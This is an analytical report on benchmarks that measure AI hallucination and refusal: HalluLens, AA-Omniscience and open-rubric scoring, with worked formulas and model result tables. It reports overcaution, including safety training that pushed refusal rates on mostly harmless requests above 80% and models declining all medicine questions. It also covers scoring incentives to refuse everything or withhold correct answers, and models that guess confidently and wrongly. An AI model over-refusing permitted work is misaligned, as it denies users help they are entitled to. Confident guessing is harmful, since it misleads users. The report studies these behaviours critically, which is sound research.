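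Writing new questions for each test adds little noise to the scores beyond ordinary sampling error. Over three runs, the standard deviation averaged 0.64 percentage points for the refusal rate, 1.01 for the hallucination rate per attempt and 0.56 for accuracy. With 5,000 independent questions, chance alone would produce about 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6 points. The hallucination rate varies most because it is calculated from fewer replies, since it excludes refusals. Llama 3.1 8B refused 83% of the questions and attempted only about 850.

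### GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B

Bang and colleagues tested 13 models, all from 2024. The table shows results, in percent, for the largest model from each developer. The "wrong" column is calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Model | Refused | Correct | Wrong | Wrong, of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 52.6 | 43.3 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8 | 31.6 | 11.6 | 26.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7 | 19.0 | 24.4 | 56.2 |
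| Gemma 2 27B | 19.2 | 25.6 | 55.2 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 15.9 | 18.4 | 65.6 | 78.1 |
| Mistral Nemo | 1.1 | 24.2 | 74.7 | 75.5 |

GPT-4o had the highest accuracy of all 13 models. It got 52.59% of the questions right, refused 4.13% and was wrong in 45.15% of its attempts. Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest hallucination rate, with wrong answers in 26.84% of its attempts, but it refused 56.77% of the questions and got 31.62% right. For every 100 questions, GPT-4o gave 21 more correct answers than Llama and 32 more wrong ones.

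Each model's hallucination rate covers only the questions it answered, and Llama answered fewer than half. Its lower rate therefore doesn't mean that it has more knowledge than GPT-4o. If Llama mostly declined the questions it would have got wrong, its rate would be low even with less knowledge.

The results by difficulty fit this explanation. Llama and Claude models refused more often on obscure pages, while GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo rarely refused at any level. All models got more questions right on the easier pages. But GPT-4o's hallucination rate per attempt rose on the obscure pages, while Llama 3.1 405B's stayed roughly level across the ten bins. A model's rate would stay level if it refused more often as questions got harder and answered only those it was about equally likely to get right. Refusing often isn't enough to keep the rate level. Claude 3 Sonnet refused almost exactly as many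 questions as Llama 3.1 405B, yet it was wrong in more than half of its attempts, and its rate also rose on obscure pages. Either it was worse at choosing which questions to refuse or it knew fewer of the answers, but these results don't show which.

LongWiki is the HalluLens task with long answers. It has 250 prompts that need at least a paragraph, such as a request to describe the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion. Bang and colleagues drew them only from the five easier bins, because models that refuse most prompts leave little text to assess. Llama 3.1 405B splits each answer into separate claims and checks them against passages from Wikipedia. Precision is the share of claims that the passages support. Recall counts supported claims up to a limit of 32, so that a model can't score well by writing very little.

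Llama 3.1 405B refused only 8.9% of these prompts and GPT-4o 0.1%. The passages supported 71% of GPT-4o's claims and 57% of Llama's, reversing their order on the short questions. Llama lost its lower error rate when it answered nearly everything, which suggests that much of its advantage on short questions came from choosing which ones to answer. The comparison is rough because the topics here are better known, the format is different, and the automatic verdicts agreed with human annotators on only 76.8% of 500 claims.

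### Invented names

In the third task, NonExistentRefusal, Bang and colleagues asked about things that do not exist, so a model should decline to answer. They avoided real facts because training data differs from model to model, and they could not be sure that any real fact was missing from all of it.

One half of the task uses made-up names that mix words from real ones. "Penapis lusitanica", for example, sounds like an animal but isn't one. There are 2,000 such names each for animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and the team checked them against databases of real names. In the other half, language models invent 1,950 businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and a web search confirms that the names return no results. Acceptance rates depended on which model had invented the names, so the team had three models from different companies take turns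 inventing them.

The score is the false acceptance rate, the percentage of replies that treat the invented thing as real. Lower is better. The table gives the rate for the same six models.

| Model | Mixed names | Names invented by models | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48.1 | 11.2 | 29.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5 | 13.4 | 36.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 61.0 | 20.9 | 41.0 |
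| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 18.7 | 42.3 |
| Mistral Nemo | 90.9 | 76.1 | 83.5 |

Bang and colleagues observe that these results largely track the refusal rates on real questions. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between the two is −0.82, so models that decline many real questions tend to accept few invented names. A good score on invented names may therefore show only that a model declines many requests of all kinds, since a model that refused every request would get a perfect score of zero.

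The exceptions are more informative because they show that models differ in how well they tell real subjects from invented ones. Qwen2.5 14B refused 16% of the questions about real subjects, compared with 57% for Claude 3 Sonnet, but accepted fewer invented names than Claude did. GPT-4o refused fewer questions about real subjects than Mistral 7B and accepted half as many invented names. The comparison is imperfect because one task asks for a specific fact and the other for a general description.

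Safety refusals also distort the results for mixed names. Gemma models declined all questions about medicines, real or not, so Bang and colleagues gave them a false acceptance rate of zero for invented medicines. That zero makes Gemma 2 27B look slightly better than GPT-4o on mixed names, although it accepted slightly more of the other three kinds of name, averaging 81.3% against GPT-4o's 80.6%.

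However, safety training doesn't always make a model decline ordinary factual questions. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, gives their refusal rates on a set of OR-Bench requests that look risky but are mostly harmless. Safety and preference training raised the rate from 3.6% to 81.5% for the 8B model and from 2.9% to 67.6% for the 70B model. Yet both released models attempted more than 80% of PreciseWikiQA questions. The report gives no PreciseWikiQA score from before that training, so the training may have had a smaller effect on factual questions.

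### Whether a model knows what is on Wikipedia

The term "false refusal" implies that the model could have answered. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), a study of how users respond to refusals, cites Llama 3.1 405B's result as an example of a trade-off in which a model hallucinates less but declines questions it could otherwise answer. But HalluLens only establishes that the answer is on Wikipedia, not that the model retained it.

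In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, and had it either continue the text or answer a question about the next fact. They counted a fact as stored if more than half of the gradable replies were right in either format. By this measure, the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 had stored 15% of the facts and the 27-billion-parameter version 77%, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98%.

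Models could not always answer questions about facts they had stored. Calderon and colleagues also asked about each fact in both directions, without the passage. For example, they asked where Oasis played their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as known only if the model could answer both questions, in two wordings each. The strongest models failed on a quarter to a third of the facts when they answered without reasoning first, and on 11–12% when they reasoned. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages, but without reasoning it could recall only 63.3% of those it had stored. For the most-visited fifth, the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%.

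The assumption behind the zero target is therefore roughly right about what the strongest recent models store, but badly wrong about small models. Six of the 13 models in HalluLens have between 7 and 14 billion parameters. If they resemble Gemma 3, they lack between a quarter and four fifths of such facts, and refusing is the best response they can give to questions about the missing ones.

A comparison within HalluLens supports the same conclusion. Llama 3.1 8B refused 83.1% of the questions and got 8.7% right, while Mistral 7B, a model of about the same size, refused only 7.8% and got 17.3% right. If Llama could also get 17.3% right by answering everything, it would have added about 9 correct answers and 74 wrong ones per 100 questions. It could then have answered correctly in only about one in ten of its "false" refusals. This is a guess based on another model's score, but Llama would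 have to know several times more than this for most of its refusals to be mistakes.

Meta deliberately trained Llama 3 to refuse some factual questions. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the developers took snippets of the model's training data, had Llama 3 write factual questions about them, and sampled its answers several times. Where the answers were consistently informative and wrong, they trained the model to refuse, so that it would "know what it knows". HalluLens counts such a refusal as a failure, even when the model would otherwise have given a wrong answer. This training probably helps explain why Llama 3.1 models refuse so often, though Llama 3.3 70B refused only 20% of the questions, so later changes in training can lower the rate.

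The false refusal rate is still useful to developers because it shows how much information from a known source a model fails to provide. But it is a poor measure of excessive caution alone, because a model may also refuse when it never stored the fact or cannot recall it.

### What fresh questions protect against

Public test questions tend to end up in training data, and a model can then repeat memorized answers. Writing new questions for every test largely prevents this. Only the questions are new, though, because the facts they ask about are supposed to be in the training data.

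Developers could train a model specifically for PreciseWikiQA, although Bang and colleagues call the task "ungameable" in their preprint. The code is public and the pool of pages is fixed for each version of the dataset, so a developer could generate a million questions in the same style and train on them. That could teach a model more facts from those 44,754 pages than from the rest of Wikipedia, or teach it when to refuse questions of this type. Llama 3's developers used almost the same method in training: they took a passage, had a Llama model write a question, and checked the answers. This was before HalluLens, so it was not an attempt to raise the score, but it shows that a model can get practice at this kind of test without seeing any of the test questions. A Llama model also writes and grades the questions in PreciseWikiQA. The HalluLens team used three companies' models to invent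 names for NonExistentRefusal, but did not take a similar precaution for PreciseWikiQA.

Fresh questions also make scores from different papers harder to compare. The small variation over three runs was measured with one question writer and one grader. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026), which tests language models that refine a whole text in steps, replaced Llama with Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles. This may have changed the difficulty of the questions and the strictness of the grading, so a difference of several points from the 2025 table might not reflect a difference between the models. *Apertus 1.5* also changes the formula. It reports hallucinations as a share of all questions, roughly 60% to 70% for the two new models. Bang and colleagues report them as a share of attempts, which would give about 70% to 85%.

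## AA-Omniscience and the net score

Artificial Analysis released AA-Omniscience in November 2025. The benchmark takes off one point for a wrong answer and gives zero points for a refusal, whereas HalluLens counts a refusal as a failure. Its main figure, the Omniscience Index, is a net score from −100 to 100. The first version had 6,000 closed-book questions, and a shorter version replaced it in October 2026.

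### Questions written by GPT-5

The questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain for science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose fields that together account for 44% of US wages, where people increasingly use language models and where the work depends on exact facts. They contrast the knowledge these fields require with "trivia style" knowledge, though some of their questions look a lot like trivia. One is which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in Loveless v. Diehl, which the Arkansas Supreme Court decided in 1963.

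An automated agent running on GPT-5 writes the questions. It takes facts from authoritative sources, such as official software documentation, and drafts questions with short, exact answers. It then checks each draft for ambiguity and dependence on the source text, and revises or discards any that fail. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many correct answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case from 2020. Another draft asked what error "the example of super.prop" throws, which makes sense only to someone reading the source page, so the agent rewrote it to name the JavaScript operation. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified because that tests knowledge of the document rather than of Python.

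Jackson and colleagues also tested each question on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard. Fewer than 2% of the questions concern facts first published in 2025, so models with older training data are at little disadvantage.

People only review and validate the questions, so extending the benchmark takes little human work. Unlike the SimpleQA team, Jackson and colleagues published no estimate of the share of faulty questions, and the firm later corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 may favor its own family of models. Even with any such advantage, GPT-5 scored only about −10 at launch.

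### The prompt and the four grades

The prompt names the topic and tells the model to give only the answer. If the model does not know the answer, or needs more context or tools, the prompt tells it to say so, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Epoch AI, by contrast, adds an instruction to SimpleQA Verified to make models guess. But the prompt does not state the penalty for a wrong answer. Under the net score, answering raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% sure. The model cannot work out this threshold from being told only that errors are worse than refusals, so it might decline at 70% confidence and lower its expected score.

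A grader then marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. At launch the grader was a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human graders more closely than the three other models that Jackson and colleagues tried. A partly correct answer scores zero, one point less than a correct answer and one point more than an incorrect one, but the launch instructions don't separate these grades clearly. One example marks "1.5" as incorrect when the reference is NumPy version 1.5.0, yet describes the answer as "correct but incomplete". Against a reference of 100 million, "100.2 million" is correct, but against a reference of 28 million, "28.1 million" is only partly correct.

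Each model answers the full set once. The team repeated the test ten times for a sample of models and found a standard deviation below 0.005 in the net score. This figure must refer to a scale from −1 to 1, because on a scale from −100 to 100 it would be smaller than the effect of a single question. It is therefore equivalent to less than half a point on the −100 to 100 scale. Repeating the same questions doesn't measure how much the score depends on which questions were chosen. With 6,000 questions, that choice adds a margin of about two points either way for a model scoring near zero.

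### The launch results

Of the 36 models, only Claude 4.1 Opus (called Claude Opus 4.1 in the FACTS results), GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. The table compares it with three other models, and all figures except the net score are percentages. The figures for wrong answers and the scores of the last two models are calculated from the rounded figures that Jackson and colleagues published.

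| Model | Correct | Wrong | Refused or partly correct | Hallucination rate per missed question | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64 | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26 | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81 | −10 |

("High" is a setting for how long the model reasons. The launch announcement gives both 26% and 28% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, and the paper gives 26%.)

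Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy. For every 100 questions, GPT-5 gave 3 more correct answers than Claude 4.1 Opus and 18 more wrong ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered less than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5 but had a higher net score. Grok 4's net score is above zero by much less than the margin of error, so the number of models above zero could easily have been two.

No model led in every domain. Claude 4.1 Opus came first in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in the combined science domain. Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model, came sixteenth overall but seventh in science. A user who needs a model for only one domain might therefore choose a different one from the overall winner.

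### Four groups of models

Jackson and colleagues plot accuracy against the net score and divide the plot into four quadrants. They interpret accuracy as a measure of knowledge and the net score as a measure of reliability.

- Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 are high on both.
- Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B have less knowledge but are more reliable. Jackson and colleagues suggest such models for work with search tools, since a model that recognises a gap in its knowledge can look the fact up.
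- GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Flash are among the ten most accurate models, but give so many wrong answers that they count as less reliable.
- The last group knows little and guesses often.

The division is relative to the 36 models and this set of questions, as the paper acknowledges. The two axes also overlap, because the net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers. A model can score higher on "reliability" by learning more facts, without changing how it handles the ones it does not know. The paper credits Grok 4's group with "effective calibration", yet Grok 4 gave wrong answers to 64% of the questions it did not answer correctly, and about half of its attempts were wrong. It is in the top group mainly because it knows a lot. Plotting accuracy against the share of attempts that are wrong would better separate knowledge from reliability.

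### The link with general ability

At launch, the net score often disagreed with the firm's Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten other tests of reasoning, coding, knowledge and tool use. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but poorly on AA-Omniscience, because they guessed so often. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, beat Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast on the net score, although both are more capable in general. The same Llama model refused more than half of HalluLens's short questions. Jackson and colleagues conclude that general benchmarks are a poor guide for choosing a model when factual reliability matters.

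They base this argument on a plot and a handful of exceptions, so the link is weak rather than absent. By September 2026 it looked stronger among the best models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the top net scores, 44 and 43, on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard, and *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that they also shared first place on the Intelligence Index. Part of this link is automatic, because AA-Omniscience has counted towards the index since January 2026.

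### A model that refuses everything

A model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth at launch, so 33 of the 36 models would have done at least as well by refusing everything. Jackson and colleagues reply that no model behaves this way. The lowest attempt rate among the 36 was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%. They also suggest that a later version could deduct half a point for a wrong answer. A model that attempted every question and got half of them right would then score 25 instead of 0, while a model that refused everything would still score 0.

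The first reply describes how the models behaved in 2025, before developers had any reason to train for this benchmark, but it does not remove the incentive. The second would work better. With a penalty of half a point, Claude 4.1 Opus would have scored about 20, Grok 4 just under 20, GPT-5 about 14 and Claude 4.5 Haiku about 5, so all four would have beaten a model that refused every question. However, the break-even confidence would fall from 50% to 33%, so the benchmark would reward answers that are wrong up to two thirds of the time.

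There is also a case for keeping the formula. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, a model that is usually wrong is worse than no model for these questions. Constant refusal ranked high mostly because the questions were hard, and it lost that rank as models improved. In early 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 33, Gemini 3 Pro Preview second with 16 and Claude Opus 4.6 third with 14. In June Claude Fable 5 scored 40 at its launch, mainly through higher accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A negative score on questions chosen for difficulty doesn't mean that a model is usually wrong in everyday use.

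### Why the hallucination rate rises with knowledge

AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of replies that were not correct. Suppose two models each give 20 wrong answers to 100 questions. The first gets 20 right, which leaves 80 replies that were not correct, so its rate is 20/80, or 25%. The second gets 70 right, which leaves 30, so its rate is 20/30, or 67%. The second model has a much higher hallucination rate even though it gives the same number of wrong answers and more than three times as many correct ones.

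The rate does reflect a real difference between the two models. Of the questions each did not answer correctly, the first model declined three quarters and the second only a third. This matters to a developer who wants to know whether a model declines to answer rather than giving a wrong answer.

Two versions of the same model show how large the effect can be. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 on the original 6,000 questions. Its accuracy was 67.2%, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, and its hallucination rate was 72.6%, up from 63.6%. Wrong answers rose only from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions, much less than the nine-point jump in the hallucination rate might suggest. The new model gave 1.8 more correct answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so its net score didn't change. If the number of wrong answers had stayed the same, the hallucination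 rate would still have risen to 67.1%, so more than a third of the increase comes from the model answering more questions correctly.

Faulty questions inflate the hallucination rate more for strong models. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong, a model that answered those questions correctly would be wrongly marked down on 3 of every 100 questions. Those 3 would be about 5% of the questions missed by a model with 36% accuracy, and about 9% for a model with 68% accuracy. The true share of faulty questions is unknown, but they probably account for some of the best models' hallucination rate.

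A model that knows very little can still get a low hallucination rate by declining nearly every question. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate on the AA-Omniscience leaderboard, at 1%, but ranked far below the top models on both accuracy and net score.

### Version 1.1

The October 2026 version has 3,000 questions on the same 42 topics. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm removed questions that models had come to answer too easily and the 600 questions it had published from the first version. It also added new questions and corrected others that were ambiguous or contained errors. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Most models score lower on the new one because the easy questions are gone, but Claude Fable 5.1's score rose from 43 to 46.

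Artificial Analysis introduced the current grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, two months before the new questions. It is the third grader, after Gemini 2.5 Flash, which went out of service, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in August that the switch to Luna, made together with changes to other tests, moved most models by less than a point on the Intelligence Index. AA-Omniscience is only a small part of that index, so its own scores may have moved further. Claude Fable 5 had a net score of 40 in June, and its September figures work out at about 43. The new grader is the most likely explanation, although the firm may also have run the model again. The three-point difference is larger than the gap between many neighbouring models on the leaderboard.

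Artificial Analysis again published some of the questions and kept the rest private. It compared net scores on the two parts for 86 models and found a correlation of 0.991, with scores on the public questions lower by 0.2 points on average. Developers can therefore use the public questions to estimate a model's overall result. The comparison dates from the launch of the new version, before anyone could have trained on its public questions, so the close match may not hold for later models. If a later model scored much higher on the public part than on the private part, that would suggest it had been trained on the public questions.

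These were the leaders at the start of November 2026, before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. "Max" and "xhigh" are effort settings.

| Place | Net score | Accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 68% | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max), 48 | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh), 67% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 46 | Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh), 66% | Command A+, 14% |

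With 3,000 questions, the margin of error is two to three points either way, so Gemini 4 Carbon's lead is reliable, but the order of the two Claude models is uncertain.

The published figures imply that Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and declined or only partly answered the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and 22% wrong. Per 100 questions, it gave about 9 more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and 17 more wrong ones, so roughly a third of its additional answers were right, well below the 50% needed to raise its net score. With the half-point penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggested, the two models would be almost level, at about 56 and 57. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% came with lower accuracy, which must have been below about 48%, or its net score would have put it in the top three.

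### What "Default Fallback" means

On the leaderboard, the Claude models in this table are labeled "Default Fallback", which refers to the safety mechanism that passes flagged requests to another Claude model. Artificial Analysis explained in September that the substitutes for Claude Fable 5.1 are Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 takes blocked requests in biology, chemistry and the life sciences, while Opus 4.8 takes those about offensive hacking techniques. Claude Opus 5.5 has the same kind of switch, but Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the substitute only as a less capable model.

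In Artificial Analysis's June test of Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions in its place. Opus 4.8 probably knows somewhat less but may also guess less often, so the substitution could move the net score in either direction. For Fable 5.1, the firm reports only that substitute answers made up about 4% of output by length, averaged over the whole Intelligence Index. That average doesn't show how many AA-Omniscience questions another model answered.

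### The weight in the overall index

AA-Omniscience supplies 15% of the Intelligence Index, but the index does not use the net score. It gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the "non-hallucination rate", which is one minus the hallucination rate, a weight of 5%, according to Artificial Analysis. With accuracy C and hallucination rate h, both as fractions, a model earns

10C + 5(1 − h)

index points. This rule has its own break-even confidence. Suppose a model replaces a very small share ε of refusals with answers that have a probability p of being right. If the answers are right, C rises by ε. But h rises too, by hε/(1 − C), because the same number of wrong answers is now divided by fewer missed questions. If the answers are wrong, C stays the same and h rises by ε/(1 − C). Gains and losses balance when

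p × (10 − 5h/(1 − C)) = (1 − p) × 5/(1 − C).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − C)/5 and solving for p gives

p = 1/(2(1 − C) + (1 − h)).

A model that answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 30 wrongly, and refuses 30, has a C of 0.4 and an h of 30/60, or 0.5, so its break-even confidence is 1/(1.2 + 0.5), about 59%. Calculating the effect of replacing one refusal with an answer gives the same result. A wrong answer raises h to 31/60, which lowers the index by 0.083 points. A correct answer adds 0.1 points for accuracy but raises h to 30/59, which subtracts 0.042, for a net gain of 0.058. The expected gain and loss are equal when the answer has about a 59% chance of being correct.

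The threshold starts at 33% for a model with no correct and no wrong answers, and rises with both C and h. It is about 58% for Gemini 4 Carbon. For Claude Fable 5.1, with the September figures of 67.2% and 72.6%, the formula gives 108%, which no answer can reach. Replacing a refusal with a correct answer lowers the index whenever h is greater than 2(1 − C), because the rise in the hallucination rate lowers the index by more than the extra accuracy raises it.

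In practice this hardly matters. Claude Fable 5.1 could gain at most about 0.01 index points by withholding correct answers, whereas it would gain about 0.15 points by refusing one question in every 100 that it now answers wrongly. Still, a scoring rule should never penalise a correct answer, and the net score avoids doing so by using a fixed penalty.

The index also still rewards constant refusal, since a model that declined every question would earn 5 of the 15 available points. GPT-5 would earn slightly less with its launch figures. A model that answered every question would need more than 50% accuracy to beat 5 points. Among current leaders, Gemini 4 Carbon earns about 10.3 points and Claude Fable 5.1 about 8.4, even though Fable has the higher accuracy. A two-point gap is large at the top of the index, where the models in second to fifth place in Artificial Analysis' September ranking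 were within two points of each other.

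## Open-rubric tests, which tell the model what an error costs

The AA-Omniscience prompt tells a model that a wrong answer is worse than a refusal, and an open rubric also states how much worse. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang at OpenAI, with Santosh Vempala at Georgia Tech, proposed adding open rubrics to the prompts of ordinary benchmarks because they think the usual scoring teaches models to guess. They posted a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version with an experiment in April 2026.

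### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Right-or-wrong grading gives a wrong answer and a refusal the same zero, so a guess never scores worse than a refusal. Kalai and colleagues prove the slightly stronger result that refusing is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the answer. Some plausible reply must be correct, so at least one has a chance above zero of being right, and giving that reply scores higher on average than the zero for a refusal. The proof assumes that every question has a correct answer other than "I don't know", so it doesn't cover unanswerable questions where refusing gets credit.

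It is less certain that scoring by accuracy makes models guess. Developers choose training data, architectures and methods partly by their effect on benchmark scores, and a method that makes a model refuse more tends to lower its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues argue that selection for accuracy therefore produces models that guess, but they don't test this on the history of any model. Other influences must matter too, because some developers have released models that refuse very often, such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

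Selection comes after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, and a model whose probabilities match its training text. They prove that the model's error rate on these facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the text, even if the text has no errors.

To find out how common right-or-wrong grading is, Kalai and colleagues looked at four influential leaderboards in June 2025. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing tests, while SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (hard academic questions), each use their own test. Together they use ten benchmarks, nine of which give no credit for a refusal: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, the hardest part of MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and HLE. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model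 to rate replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair one with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" may score lower than a reply with hallucinations.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and most of them test reasoning, coding or following instructions rather than recall of facts. HELM's wider collection includes tests in which "I don't know" is sometimes the right answer, and Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index gives some credit for refusals.

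HLE also publishes a calibration error, but this does not measure hallucination, because a model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence each time would have a calibration error of zero.

### o4-mini and GPT-5-mini

Accuracy doesn't distinguish wrong answers from refusals, as the results below for two OpenAI models show. The first two rows come from a September 2025 blog post by Kalai and colleagues, who took the figures from OpenAI's report on GPT-5. The other rows come from a later run by Kalai and colleagues for the *Nature* article. All figures are percentages of SimpleQA's questions.

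| Test | Model | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's report | GPT-5-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |
| OpenAI's report | o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| New run, usual prompt | GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| New run, usual prompt | o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| New run, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| New run, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

With the usual prompt, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini in both tests, but it gave about three to four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt set no penalty for errors and told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini scored 1.6 points higher. Its lower accuracy under the usual prompt was therefore due to refusals, not less knowledge.

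When told to guess in the new run, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions in every 100 and got about 6 more right. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on only 9% of the questions it had previously declined, so refusing them was better unless the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about a tenth of a point.

### Threshold and penalty

An open rubric has one parameter, the threshold t, which is the break-even confidence. The prompt can state that a refusal earns t points and a wrong answer earns 0, or that a wrong answer loses L = t/(1 − t) points and a refusal earns 0. A correct answer earns 1 point in both versions.

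Subtracting t from every score in the first version and dividing by 1 − t gives the second:

- correct: (1 − t)/(1 − t) = 1
- refusal: (t − t)/(1 − t) = 0
- wrong: (0 − t)/(1 − t) = −L

With t = 0.75, the version that gives credit for refusals scores a correct answer 1, a refusal 0.75 and an error 0. Subtracting 0.75 and dividing by 0.25 converts these to 1, 0 and −3, the scores in the version that penalizes errors. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and refuses 30. It averages (60 + 22.5)/100 = 0.825 with credit for refusals and (60 − 30)/100 = 0.30 with the penalty, and the same conversion turns 0.825 into 0.30. The two versions therefore rank models identically at any one threshold, though their scores can differ widely. A model that refuses every question scores 0.75 in the first and 0 in the second.

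Hidden penalties are much older than this proposal, but Kalai and colleagues add the idea of stating the penalty in the prompt. If the penalty is hidden, no single model can be best in general (unless it is always right), because a higher penalty favors a more cautious model. If it is stated, one model could be best at every penalty by changing how often it answers. Kalai and colleagues also want to put these rubrics into established tests such as SWE-bench, because separate hallucination tests have little influence while the main scores still reward guessing.

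### The experiment with four models

For the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues tested whether an open rubric would give developers a reason to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. In February 2026 they gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all with default settings. GPT-4.1 graded the replies.

The method, which they call a mitigation, has the same model answer the question twice, independently, and then judge whether the two answers agree. The system returns the first answer if they agree and "I don't know" if they don't. The baseline is the average score of the same two answers without the check, so luck in sampling affects the method and the baseline equally.

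The team ran everything with the usual prompt and with a stated rubric at t = 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The rubrics used the version that gives credit for refusals. The prompt at t = 0 includes an instruction never to abstain, so the mitigation there has the model pick the better of its two answers instead.

The table shows scores per 100 questions, first without the mitigation and then with it. A score with no penalty is simply accuracy.

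| Model | Usual prompt, no penalty | Usual prompt, penalty 1 | Stated rubric, no penalty | Stated rubric, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

With the usual prompt, the mitigation lowered all four models' accuracy by 3 to 13 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Under the stated rubrics, it raised every score, including those with error penalties of 3 and 9.

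With a penalty of 1, the share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the penalized score. This gives the three rates for the usual prompt, again before and after the mitigation:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 |

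With the mitigation, GPT-5 gave 7 fewer correct answers and 30 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, so its score improves if the penalty for a wrong answer is above about a quarter of a point. Gemini 3 Pro gave 10 fewer correct answers and 19 fewer wrong ones, so its score improves only if the penalty is above about half a point. At a penalty of 1 point, the mitigation helped Claude Opus 4.5 least, perhaps because it already declined a third of the questions.

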